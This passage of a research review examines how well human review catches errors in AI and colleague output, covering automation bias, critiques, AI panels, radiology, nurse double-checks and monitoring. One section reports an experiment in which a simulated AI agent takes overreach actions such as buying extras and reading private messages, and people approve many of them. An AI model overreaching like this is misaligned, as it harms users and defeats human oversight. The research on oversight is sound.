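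Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. It rose by 5.3 points on questions the model had got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues describe this as overreliance, but the advice was much less useful when the model was wrong, rather than harmful on average. In theory, the second answer could have helped people catch the model's errors, but they tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

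The potential gain from human review was also small in this study. Across the full test set, combining human and AI answers gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The model was wrong and the human answer right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were.

### Critiques that point out flaws

A critique seems less likely to cause overreliance than an explanation supporting an answer, because it gives the reader reasons to doubt the answer. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who read its critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer programs. Jain and colleagues note that it outperformed individual people, but that people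 working with it did no better than the model alone. CriticGPT also reported some mistakes that did not exist, but people and the model together made fewer of these false reports than the model alone.

Those experiments established that AI critiques can help people find real errors. But counting the flaws people find doesn't measure how often they reject correct work, which false reports like CriticGPT's could lead them to do. People's ability to filter out such reports is one good reason to keep a person in the process.

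Someone also has to judge whether a critique is right. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, proposed that this should be easier than judging the original work, because the critique has already identified the important steps. They also proposed that judging a critique of a critique should be easier still. (This is a different group from the one that trained models on human ratings.)

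The researchers first tested the idea with 32 graduates reviewing each other's work. On school mathematics questions, people working alone got 66% right. People who saw two earlier answers got 83%, and people who also saw two critiques of those answers got 91%. Some improvement would be expected because more people worked on each question, but a majority vote among people answering independently, with a similar amount of total work, reached only 82%.

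The gains were less consistent when AI models wrote the answers and critiques. The graduates answered harder mathematics questions and questions from an English exam, with help from a smaller or larger version of the Qwen2.5 model. The table shows the share they got right.

| Questions and model | No help | Two AI answers | Answers and critiques | Answers, critiques and critiques of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
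| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. With the critiques added, people answered between two fewer and five more questions correctly out of 64. The further level of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four tests, but all these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

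In three of the four tests, people who read the AI's critiques were 5 to 9 points more accurate than the critiques themselves. In the fourth, they were slightly less accurate. So people weren't just copying the AI reviewers' conclusions.

Confidence generally rose with accuracy, but not always in proportion. For the smaller model's mathematics answers, adding critiques raised average confidence from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, while people got only two more questions right. These averages combine questions the AI got right with those it got wrong, so we can't tell from them whether the critiques helped people reject bad answers or made them more willing to accept good and bad answers alike.

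### Checking court cases with cited evidence

One of the clearest successes comes from a task in which people could quickly check the AI's work. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that brought a case, made because the other side did not respond. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so errors in a claim often go unchallenged unless court staff notice them in the about four minutes they have per case.

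*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that should have been corrected before the judgment was granted.

The researchers then built an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each of seven legal requirements, it finds relevant pages in the case file and extracts quotations. A program discards any quotation it can't find in the file. The assistant then recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied, explains why, and links each quotation to the original page so that reviewers can check it and disagree.

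To test the assistant, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. The published rates correspond to the following numbers of defective cases that the students wrongly accepted:

| What the defect should have led to | Defective cases accepted without AI | Defective cases accepted with AI | Sound cases accepted without AI | Sound cases accepted with AI |
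|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 3 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 82% | 91% |
| A smaller judgment | 7 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 93% | 91% |
| A corrected claim | 6 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 69% | 82% |

Students with the assistant accepted fewer defective cases of every kind and more sound cases in two of the three categories. Few results in this field show both improvements. But there were few defective cases, and most of the fall in false acceptances came from cases that should have led to a smaller judgment. For the most serious defects, the difference was a single case. The evidence that the assistant reduced false rejections is stronger, because there were many more sound cases.

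Across all the requirements, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and students took about 26% less time. Their confidence rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. In the consultancy experiment, by contrast, people became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

The students sometimes relied too much on the assistant, accepting some wrong recommendations on requirements that students working alone had judged correctly. But they caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from following its correct recommendations than they lost from following its wrong ones.

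Accuracy probably improved partly because finding the last payment date in files that averaged about 55 pages took much longer than checking a date on a highlighted page. The gains were largest for requirements that involved this kind of search. For example, accuracy on the last payment date and the legal time limit rose from 78% to 88%. When students only had to compare figures in known places, accuracy rose by about one point.

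The assistant's recommendations were also 87% to 98% accurate, depending on the requirement, while the fact-checking system was only 60.5% accurate on its difficult sentences. The law students therefore saw far fewer wrong recommendations, which makes it hard to tell how much of the success came from citations making errors easier to catch and how much came from there being few errors to catch. The experiment compared the assistant only with no assistance. Testing a version without citations would have helped to separate the two effects.

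The time limit may also have exaggerated the benefit. Students had ten minutes per case, and the website automatically marked any requirement they hadn't reached as satisfied. If students without the assistant ran out of time more often, some of their false acceptances may have been requirements they never checked. But court staff have even less time, so the assistant could help them more than it helped the students. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

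Court staff are also more experienced than the students, and many have reviewed hundreds of cases. In the fact-checking study, practice removed the benefit of AI evidence and made the full output harmful, so the students' results may not carry over to court staff. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

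## Experiments with people who see that others agree or have approved

The law students could check every quotation the assistant gave them, but an approval tells readers only that someone else looked at the text or agrees with it, and adds no evidence about the subject. To measure the effect of such signals, researchers can keep the content the same and change what people learn about who wrote it or who agrees with it.

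### Labels that describe who was involved

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested source labels on short comments about news articles. They told 505 people in the United States that the comments came from a human, from AI, from a "human with AI assistance" or from "AI with human assistance", or gave no source. People had in fact written all the comments with help from AI. Each participant rated the logic of 32 comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, an error in reasoning such as arguing that a product must be good because everyone buys it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they trusted the commenter.

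| Label | Logic of sound comments | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The labels did not significantly change the ratings of sound comments, but fallacious comments scored almost a point higher with either of the first two labels than with no label. These two labels therefore made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad. People who saw them also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less carefully. Yet they were about as confident in their ratings as everyone else.

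The two mixed labels had very different effects. When Nahar and colleagues asked how the comments had been written, people tended to describe "human with AI assistance" as a person's ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" as AI writing that a person had checked or guided. The second label is much closer to human approval of an AI draft. Compared with the plain "AI" label, it raised trust from 2.93 to 3.06 and the rating of fallacious comments from 2.53 to 2.59, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

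So people gave extra credit to a human author, but not measurably to a human helper. This mildly eases the worry that a "human in the loop" makes AI output look better than it is. However, "assistance" is much vaguer than "approved by a qualified reviewer", and only 67% of the people who saw the assistance label could identify it afterwards, compared with 86% to 88% for the other three labels. Each person also saw only one label, so nobody could compare a checked comment with an unchecked one.

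Three AI models gave similar ratings regardless of the label. This kind of label may therefore affect models less than people, although in the experiments on self-correction, models did respond to labels that separated a claim from their own reasoning.

### Groups of AI advisers that agree

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of AI agents that agree affects people's opinions, apart from what the agents say. In the experiment, 94 people discussed social issues with one, three or five agents, and the content of the discussion was kept consistent across the groups. When several agents presented a position, people felt more social pressure and moved further toward it than when one agent did. Five agents had no more influence than three, and more people in the five-agent group rejected the arguments and moved the other way. The issues had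 no correct answers, so we can't tell from these changes whether people's judgement got better or worse.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, studied how agreement develops during a conversation. Their 127 participants gave their opinions on a factual statement and a question of values, then discussed each with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. In the first group, all three agents opposed the participant. In the second, one opposed the participant and two agreed. The third group started like the second, but one supporter switched sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

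On the factual statements, unanimous opposition changed people's opinions fastest and most. Midway through the conversation, it had also made them 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations more confident than the group with a lone dissenter, whose opinions changed least and most slowly. When the supporters switched sides one by one, confidence rose later but ended 0.77 standard deviations higher than in the lone-dissenter group. Effects on questions of values were smaller and less consistent.

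The design makes it hard to tell whether the dissenter slowed people down. The dissenter argued against the participant, but two other agents agreed with the participant, who therefore had less reason to change their mind. The groups also heard different arguments, and Lee and Lee did not measure whether anyone's opinion became more accurate.

The third group may be the most relevant to review. Someone reading a log in which reviewers drop their objections one after another would get the same impression of growing agreement, whether or not anyone had fixed the faults. Some participants, however, found the unexplained switches suspicious and so trusted the agents less.

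### Accuracy with one, three and five advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used questions with known answers. They gave 260 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site short profiles and asked for one of three predictions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Each person answered 50 questions, first alone and then again after seeing advice from one, three or five AI models. Every model was right on exactly 70% of the questions and gave a short explanation with each answer.

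Three advisers led to better final answers than one on the income task (73.7% correct, compared with 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68%, compared with 64%). The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But these models had all been trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors, as language models do, and the fourth and fifth models may have added little. As a second reason, Tsuchiya and Baba point out that when five advisers split three to two, people became less confident and their answers were no more accurate than before the advice.

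Agreement among the advisers greatly affected how people used the advice. This table covers the questions on which a person's first answer differed from the majority answer of a three-adviser panel.

| Task | Switched to a right answer: panel unanimous | Switched to a right answer: panel split | Gave up a right answer: panel unanimous | Gave up a right answer: panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
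| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

People were much more likely to follow a unanimous panel than a split one, whether the panel was right or wrong. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the models were usually right when they all agreed. It made people more accurate on the reoffending and dating tasks. But when every model was wrong, most people who had started with the right answer abandoned it.

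The researchers did not randomly assign which panels agreed. The models probably agreed more on clearer cases, where their advice would have been more convincing anyway, so the table may overstate the effect of agreement itself. In a follow-up with 88 more people, giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed their advice.

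### Second opinions that can disagree

An earlier study seems to suggest the opposite. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's verdict on each review, and 15 of the 20 verdicts were right. Three of the four groups also saw a second opinion from a person who had judged the review without seeing the AI's verdict. Lu and colleagues chose the people giving second opinions so that they agreed with the AI about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

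All three kinds of second opinion led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts, but also to reject more of its right ones. Both effects were strongest when the second opinion usually disagreed with the AI. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a one-point rise in the rejection of right verdicts cancelled out a three-point fall in the acceptance of wrong ones.

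In a second experiment with 516 new people, the researchers reused the same second opinions but attributed them to another person for some participants and to another AI for others. The stated source had no significant effect. Second opinions also significantly lowered accuracy in two of the four groups that saw them, including one in which participants believed they were seeing a second AI that usually agreed with the first.

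The researchers then showed second opinions only when people asked for them. Second opinions that usually agreed with the AI made people who asked at least once less likely to accept wrong verdicts, but no more likely to reject right ones. This result is promising, but these people chose to ask, so they may have differed from the people they were compared with.

### Reconciling the results

Looking at individual film reviews helps explain the apparent conflict. Lu and colleagues estimated how a second opinion changed the odds that someone would follow the AI on a particular review. Their estimates imply the rates below for a typical participant and review. The second opinions here come from the people who usually agreed with the AI.

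| Second opinion | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

In the film study, second opinions that disagreed with the AI lowered reliance on it by at least 20 percentage points, whether the AI was right or wrong. So second opinions can make people more sceptical, even if unanimous advisers make them less sceptical. Song and colleagues' agents all took the same side, while even the second opinions that agreed with the AI most often in the film study disagreed with it on nearly a quarter of the reviews.

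It is harder to explain why agreement didn't raise reliance in the film study. Agreement does seem to have raised reliance in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. When people's first answer on the income task differed from the advice, they switched 54% of the time with one adviser, 84% with three unanimous advisers and 44% with a split panel. The other two tasks show the same pattern, though the cases with unanimous panels were also clearer.

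One possible reason is that most people in the film study already followed the AI, which left little room for an increase. They also saw the second opinion contradict the AI on some reviews, which may have made them trust it less on every review. And the second opinions gave only a verdict, while the advisers in the other studies gave reasons. None of the studies tested these explanations against each other.

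People who rely on reviewed AI output may see only the agreement. If a company sends rejected drafts back until the reviewer approves them, a colleague who reads the final text never sees the reviewer's objections. In the film study, seeing disagreement made people more cautious. A debate avoids this problem because it is designed to show the disagreement.

None of these experiments held an AI's output fixed and varied only a notice that a second AI had checked it. The second film experiment comes closest. When a second AI that usually agreed with the first also agreed on a particular review, people followed the first AI slightly less often than people who saw no second opinion. By the same calculation, they followed it 78% of the time instead of 85% when it was right, and 69% instead of 75% when it was wrong. This is evidence against the idea that any sign of agreement from another AI makes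 people more trusting. But participants also saw the second AI disagree on other reviews, and it gave its own verdict instead of approving the first AI's.

The label "AI with human assistance" is the closest match to approval by a person, and it also had little or no effect. The evidence that a notice of approval alone makes people accept flawed output is therefore much weaker than the evidence that persuasive one-sided arguments do.

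### Four ratings based on one critique

Agreement among human reviewers can also be less informative than it looks if they all relied on the same source. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a trial of a new reviewing process. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique, without a score, of one paper that a major AI conference had rejected. Four people then read the critique separately and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. The conference's four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

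Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored the ratings, pulling them toward a common starting point. The exercise can't establish this because it used only one paper and had no comparison group. The conference reviewers also had a different task, in which they wrote full reviews and could change their scores after the authors replied. The critique didn't clearly imply a middling score either, since ChatGPT inferred an 8 from it.

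An editor who saw only the four new ratings could easily mistake them for four independent checks of the paper, even though two of the four people never opened it. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought the process had improved their work.

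## Experiments with people who check after a machine or a colleague

A person who checks something after a machine or a colleague is doing an independent check if they haven't seen the earlier result, and a primed check if they have. Seeing the earlier result can save time by pointing the person to likely problems, but it can also lead them to repeat the earlier reviewer's mistakes.

### Radiologists and a supposed AI system

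In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms (breast X-rays) looked, using the standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The system was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

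| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. The rates in the table imply overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Even the best group did only about as well as someone copying, yet anyone who saw the final ratings would have known that a radiologist had examined every image.

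The researchers acknowledged as a limitation that the radiologists did not rate the images without suggestions, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate even without them, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the wrong suggestions. But the suggestions probably caused part of it, because the inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the system when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

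AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also looked at those cases less, which resembles weak automation bias.

Because these experiments include so many wrong suggestions, they can't show whether AI helps on balance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants that can. Reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and took 44% less work. Both methods cleared 98.5% of people without cancer, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. So a radiologist who is easily misled by wrong suggestions can still do better with AI if those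 suggestions are rare enough.

### Doctors who consult a language model

Doctors make similar errors with language models, even after training in how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

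Doctors who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw altered ones scored 73.3%. The second figure includes three cases with no planted errors. If the second group did as well on those cases as the first, it scored about 62% on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it measured the effect of wrong advice but not whether the doctors would have done better alone.

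The course did not prevent these errors, but medical experience may offer some protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found a much smaller effect among trainees at the higher of two training levels. The size of that difference is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez discusses, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%.

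*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found a larger benefit. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and generated possible diagnoses, which the doctors saw in about half of the consultations. When they saw them, the doctors' own list of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% when they didn't.

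The assistant also ran in the background for doctors who couldn't see it, which provided the comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time, because the symptoms misled them in the same way. Much of the agreement with wrong suggestions was therefore not automation bias. The 17-point difference may be automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. The study also chose difficult cases and barred doctors without the assistant from looking anything up. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

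### Two people watching the same machine

Adding a second person seems a natural protection against automation bias. Skitka's report for NASA first measured this bias in people working alone. In simulated flights, 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that pointed out events and recommended a response.

The aid failed to point out six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. They did so even though they had been warned that the aid made mistakes and the instruments didn't, and even though they thought the aid was less reliable than it was. The aid still helped overall, since students with it handled 89 of the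 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students without it.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid had not flagged and to follow its wrong recommendations. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no less likely to miss unflagged events. This may be because a recommendation gives trained people something to verify, but nothing prompts them to look when an alert is missing.

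The study could not show why the second person didn't help, because it did not measure how much each crew member monitored the instruments. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), the Berlin researchers Cymek, Jahn and Manzey set out to measure this kind of monitoring. They had 36 people do three tasks in a simulated chemical plant, one of which was to check an automated system's diagnoses by opening the readings behind them. Some people were solely responsible for this task. Others believed that a partner was doing the same checks and that only the pair's joint result would count.

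People with a partner showed social loafing, fully checking 85 of the 144 diagnoses on average, compared with 112 for people working alone. Together, the pairs checked 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked. That was not significantly more than one person alone, but with so few pairs, a real gain of this size could easily fail to reach significance.

The automated system never failed in that experiment. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments with a similar task in which the system did fail. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. But when people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and the pairs did better than individuals.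 An earlier Berlin experiment, reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss of effort. People were evidently able to do the checks, but had less reason to when nobody would know who had done them.

Whether a 25% loss cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how many failures one person would find alone. Suppose two partners each find 25% fewer failures than they would alone, and their misses are independent. If one person alone would find 8 of 9 failures, each partner finds 6 of 9 and together they find 8 of 9, so the second person adds nothing. But if one person alone would find only 40% of the failures, each partner finds 30% and together they find 51%. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the benefit on easy tasks, where one careful person would have found nearly everything.

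### Checking after a colleague

The partners in these experiments worked at the same time, but reviewers more often work one after the other, as nurses do when they double-check a drug dose. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people checked a document for errors. When a highly reliable person had already checked it, the next person spent less time and missed more errors than people working alone. This did not happen when the earlier checker was less reliable. People seem to adjust their effort to how many errors they expect to find, which can be sensible, but they risk missing errors when a usually reliable colleague checks poorly.

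In 2022, Cymek and Manzey tested independent and primed checks in two experiments on quality control in a simulated chemical plant. Participants also had two other tasks. Neither partner reduced their effort when the second person didn't see the first person's verdicts. But when the second person saw verdicts from a partner who was nearly always right, they checked much less and missed more defects. They did not use the time they saved to work harder on their other tasks. In both experiments, the two checks together still found more defects than one person working alone.

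Cymek's 2024 study tested whether the same thing would happen when people had only one task. Participants searched 320 images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in only a tenth of them. They had to move the mouse over each blurred image to uncover it, which let Cymek record how long they searched and how much they uncovered.

The first experiment had 60 participants and used independent checks. Some participants worked alone, some believed they were the first of two inspectors, and some believed they were the second. There was no sign of loafing, as all three groups searched for about the same time and uncovered about the same amount of each image. Out of every nine targets, people working alone found 3.6, while a first and second inspector together found 6.4. Pairs also marked more false targets over the whole experiment, with three per pair compared with 1.6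 per person working alone.

The second experiment had 57 participants and used primed checks, in which second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had actually placed the marks, which were complete and correct for the first three quarters of the images. The last quarter had no marks, as if the partner had stopped paying attention, but contained nine targets.

| | Search time per image | Targets found in the last quarter (of 9) |
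|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 seconds | 3.2 |
| First inspector | 8.9 seconds | 4.0 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 seconds | 3.1 |
| Both inspectors combined | 16.0 seconds | 6.1 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone, so this experiment didn't find social loafing either. First inspectors knew that a colleague would see their marks and may have taken extra care, which could explain part of the gap between the two. However, Cymek had planned for only enough participants to detect large differences between groups, so a small loss of effort could have gone unnoticed.

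Cymek suggests that second checkers may have done so much less in the 2022 experiments because their workload was heavier. If so, a manager who approves AI summaries between other tasks is more like the participants of 2022 than those of 2024. But the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, an alert in 2022 applied to a whole batch of chemicals, while the marks in 2024 showed exactly where to look.

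### Looking without noticing

A person can also complete every step of a check and still miss more than someone working alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search images of 320 circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. About half of the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and they saw its marks on the images. The marks showed every defect on the first 240 boards but left out 5 of the 24 defects on the last 80.

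Students checking after the robot found 3.3 of these 5 defects on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet both groups spent the same time searching, uncovered the same share of each image, and said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students checking after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but took in less of what they saw. If so, an organisation could not detect the problem by recording how long reviewers spend on a document or whether they opened its sources.

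The evidence for this effect is not strong. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction, and an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.07. A company that cared only about the number of defects found would still do better with the robot, even though its inspectors had become worse at finding what the robot missed. The robot's marks covered 19 of the 24 defects on the last boards, and students added 3.3, so together they could find about 22. Students working alone found about 19.

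### Rules that people write for themselves

Sometimes the reviewer made the earlier decision. An AI agent that handles someone's email and payments can ask for approval before every action, but people may tire of the prompts. They can instead set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested whether such rules give better protection.

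The study had 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the user's request, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

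| Group | Participants | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI model decided what to ask about | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. Yan added 19 of the 35 rule writers later, without random assignment. Among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, the gap was 25 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules, and the plausible range is about 10 to 40 points. The comparison with the AI model's group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

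The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Rule writers approved 67% of the overreach actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% for people asked to approve every action. The two percentages cover different sets of decisions, so we can't conclude from this gap alone that writing rules made people careless. People asked to approve every action saw all seven overreach actions, while rule writers saw only those for which they had chosen "ask". For example, 10 of the 35 rule writers had banned access to private information, so they never saw the prompt about reading private messages. Of the 23 who did see it, 17 approved, or 74%. If the 10 had also seen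 it and all refused, the rate would have been 52%.

Applying the same assumption to all the actions blocked by a "never" rule lowers the overall approval rate from 67% to 58%. That is still well above 40%, so the missing refusals don't seem to explain the whole difference. But the groups also differed in how many prompts they saw and when they made their decisions, and more than half of the rule writers were not randomly assigned to their group. The experiment can't separate these causes from an effect of writing the rules.

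Human approval can let problems through even when an automated reviewer has caught all of them. In the group with the AI model, the model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, who knew that it sent them actions it was unsure of. They still approved 46% of the overreach actions.

Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counted any action beyond the request as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the people who approved every action were happy to allow. Also, unlike with real approval prompts, nobody's money or messages were at stake. But participants had said beforehand which kinds of action they would never want. Rule writers were later prompted about 56 overreach actions that matched one of these answers, and they approved 24. They felt about as much in control as the other two groups.

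## Review observed in hospitals, software teams, courts and public offices

In Yan's experiment, a careless approval had no consequences for the participants. People who approve real work have more to lose, but they also have less time and know which colleagues they usually trust. Researchers who observe them can rarely assign reviewers at random. Field studies are therefore better at showing what people do at a review stage than at measuring how many errors it removes.

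### Double checks by nurses

Children's hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a child receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. The observers recorded how the nurses did each check. A reviewer who didn't have that information then compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors.

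Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses.

| What the second nurse did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check, after the first nurse shared information | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A count of completed checks would suggest that the nurses followed the policy more than 90% of the time. But among doses that required a double check, errors were not significantly less common in those that got one. The odds of an error were 11% lower for checked doses, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 21% higher. A moderate benefit is still possible, because so few doses went unchecked that the estimate is imprecise. The 36 independent checks are also far too few to show whether independent checking works. The primed checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or about 350 hours in total.

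The results were better when the second check was optional. Nurses asked for one on 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The errors were also potentially less serious. A nurse who asks for a check because something seems difficult probably wants a real answer, which may not be true of a nurse who needs a second signature.

This comparison has its own problem because the nurses chose which doses to check. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in Westbrook's data that nurses asked for an optional check more often when giving a medicine by a route other than the mouth, which is probably riskier, and when they were not multitasking, which is probably safer. The first tendency would make the benefit of checking look smaller than it is, and the second would make it look larger.

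Other hospital evidence is also mixed. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies of double-checking. One found fewer errors, one found no difference, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. In a British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time. But the step most likely to expose an arithmetic mistake, having a second nurse independently calculate the dose, happened in fewer than a third of cases.

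*Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital errors, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked the medicine. The audit covered only errors, so we can't tell from it how many the checks prevented. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, 8 of the 30 units that double-checked the preparation of every drug reported at least five errors a year, as did 24 of the 35 that double-checked only high-risk drugs and 9 of the 24 with no double check. This is weak support for checking everything, because units with no double check were less likely to report that many errors than units that checked only high-risk drugs. Some units may have been better at noticing and reporting their errors.

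### Why nurses signed anyway

Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, studied the same practice through direct observation. A pharmacist spent 230 hours on three children's wards in the north of England, watching staff work and asking them to explain what they were doing. All three hospitals required independent second checks for most medicines, but nurses completed very few. One nurse described what usually happened instead. A colleague holds up a bottle, names the medicine and the amount needed, and the second nurse says yes or no.

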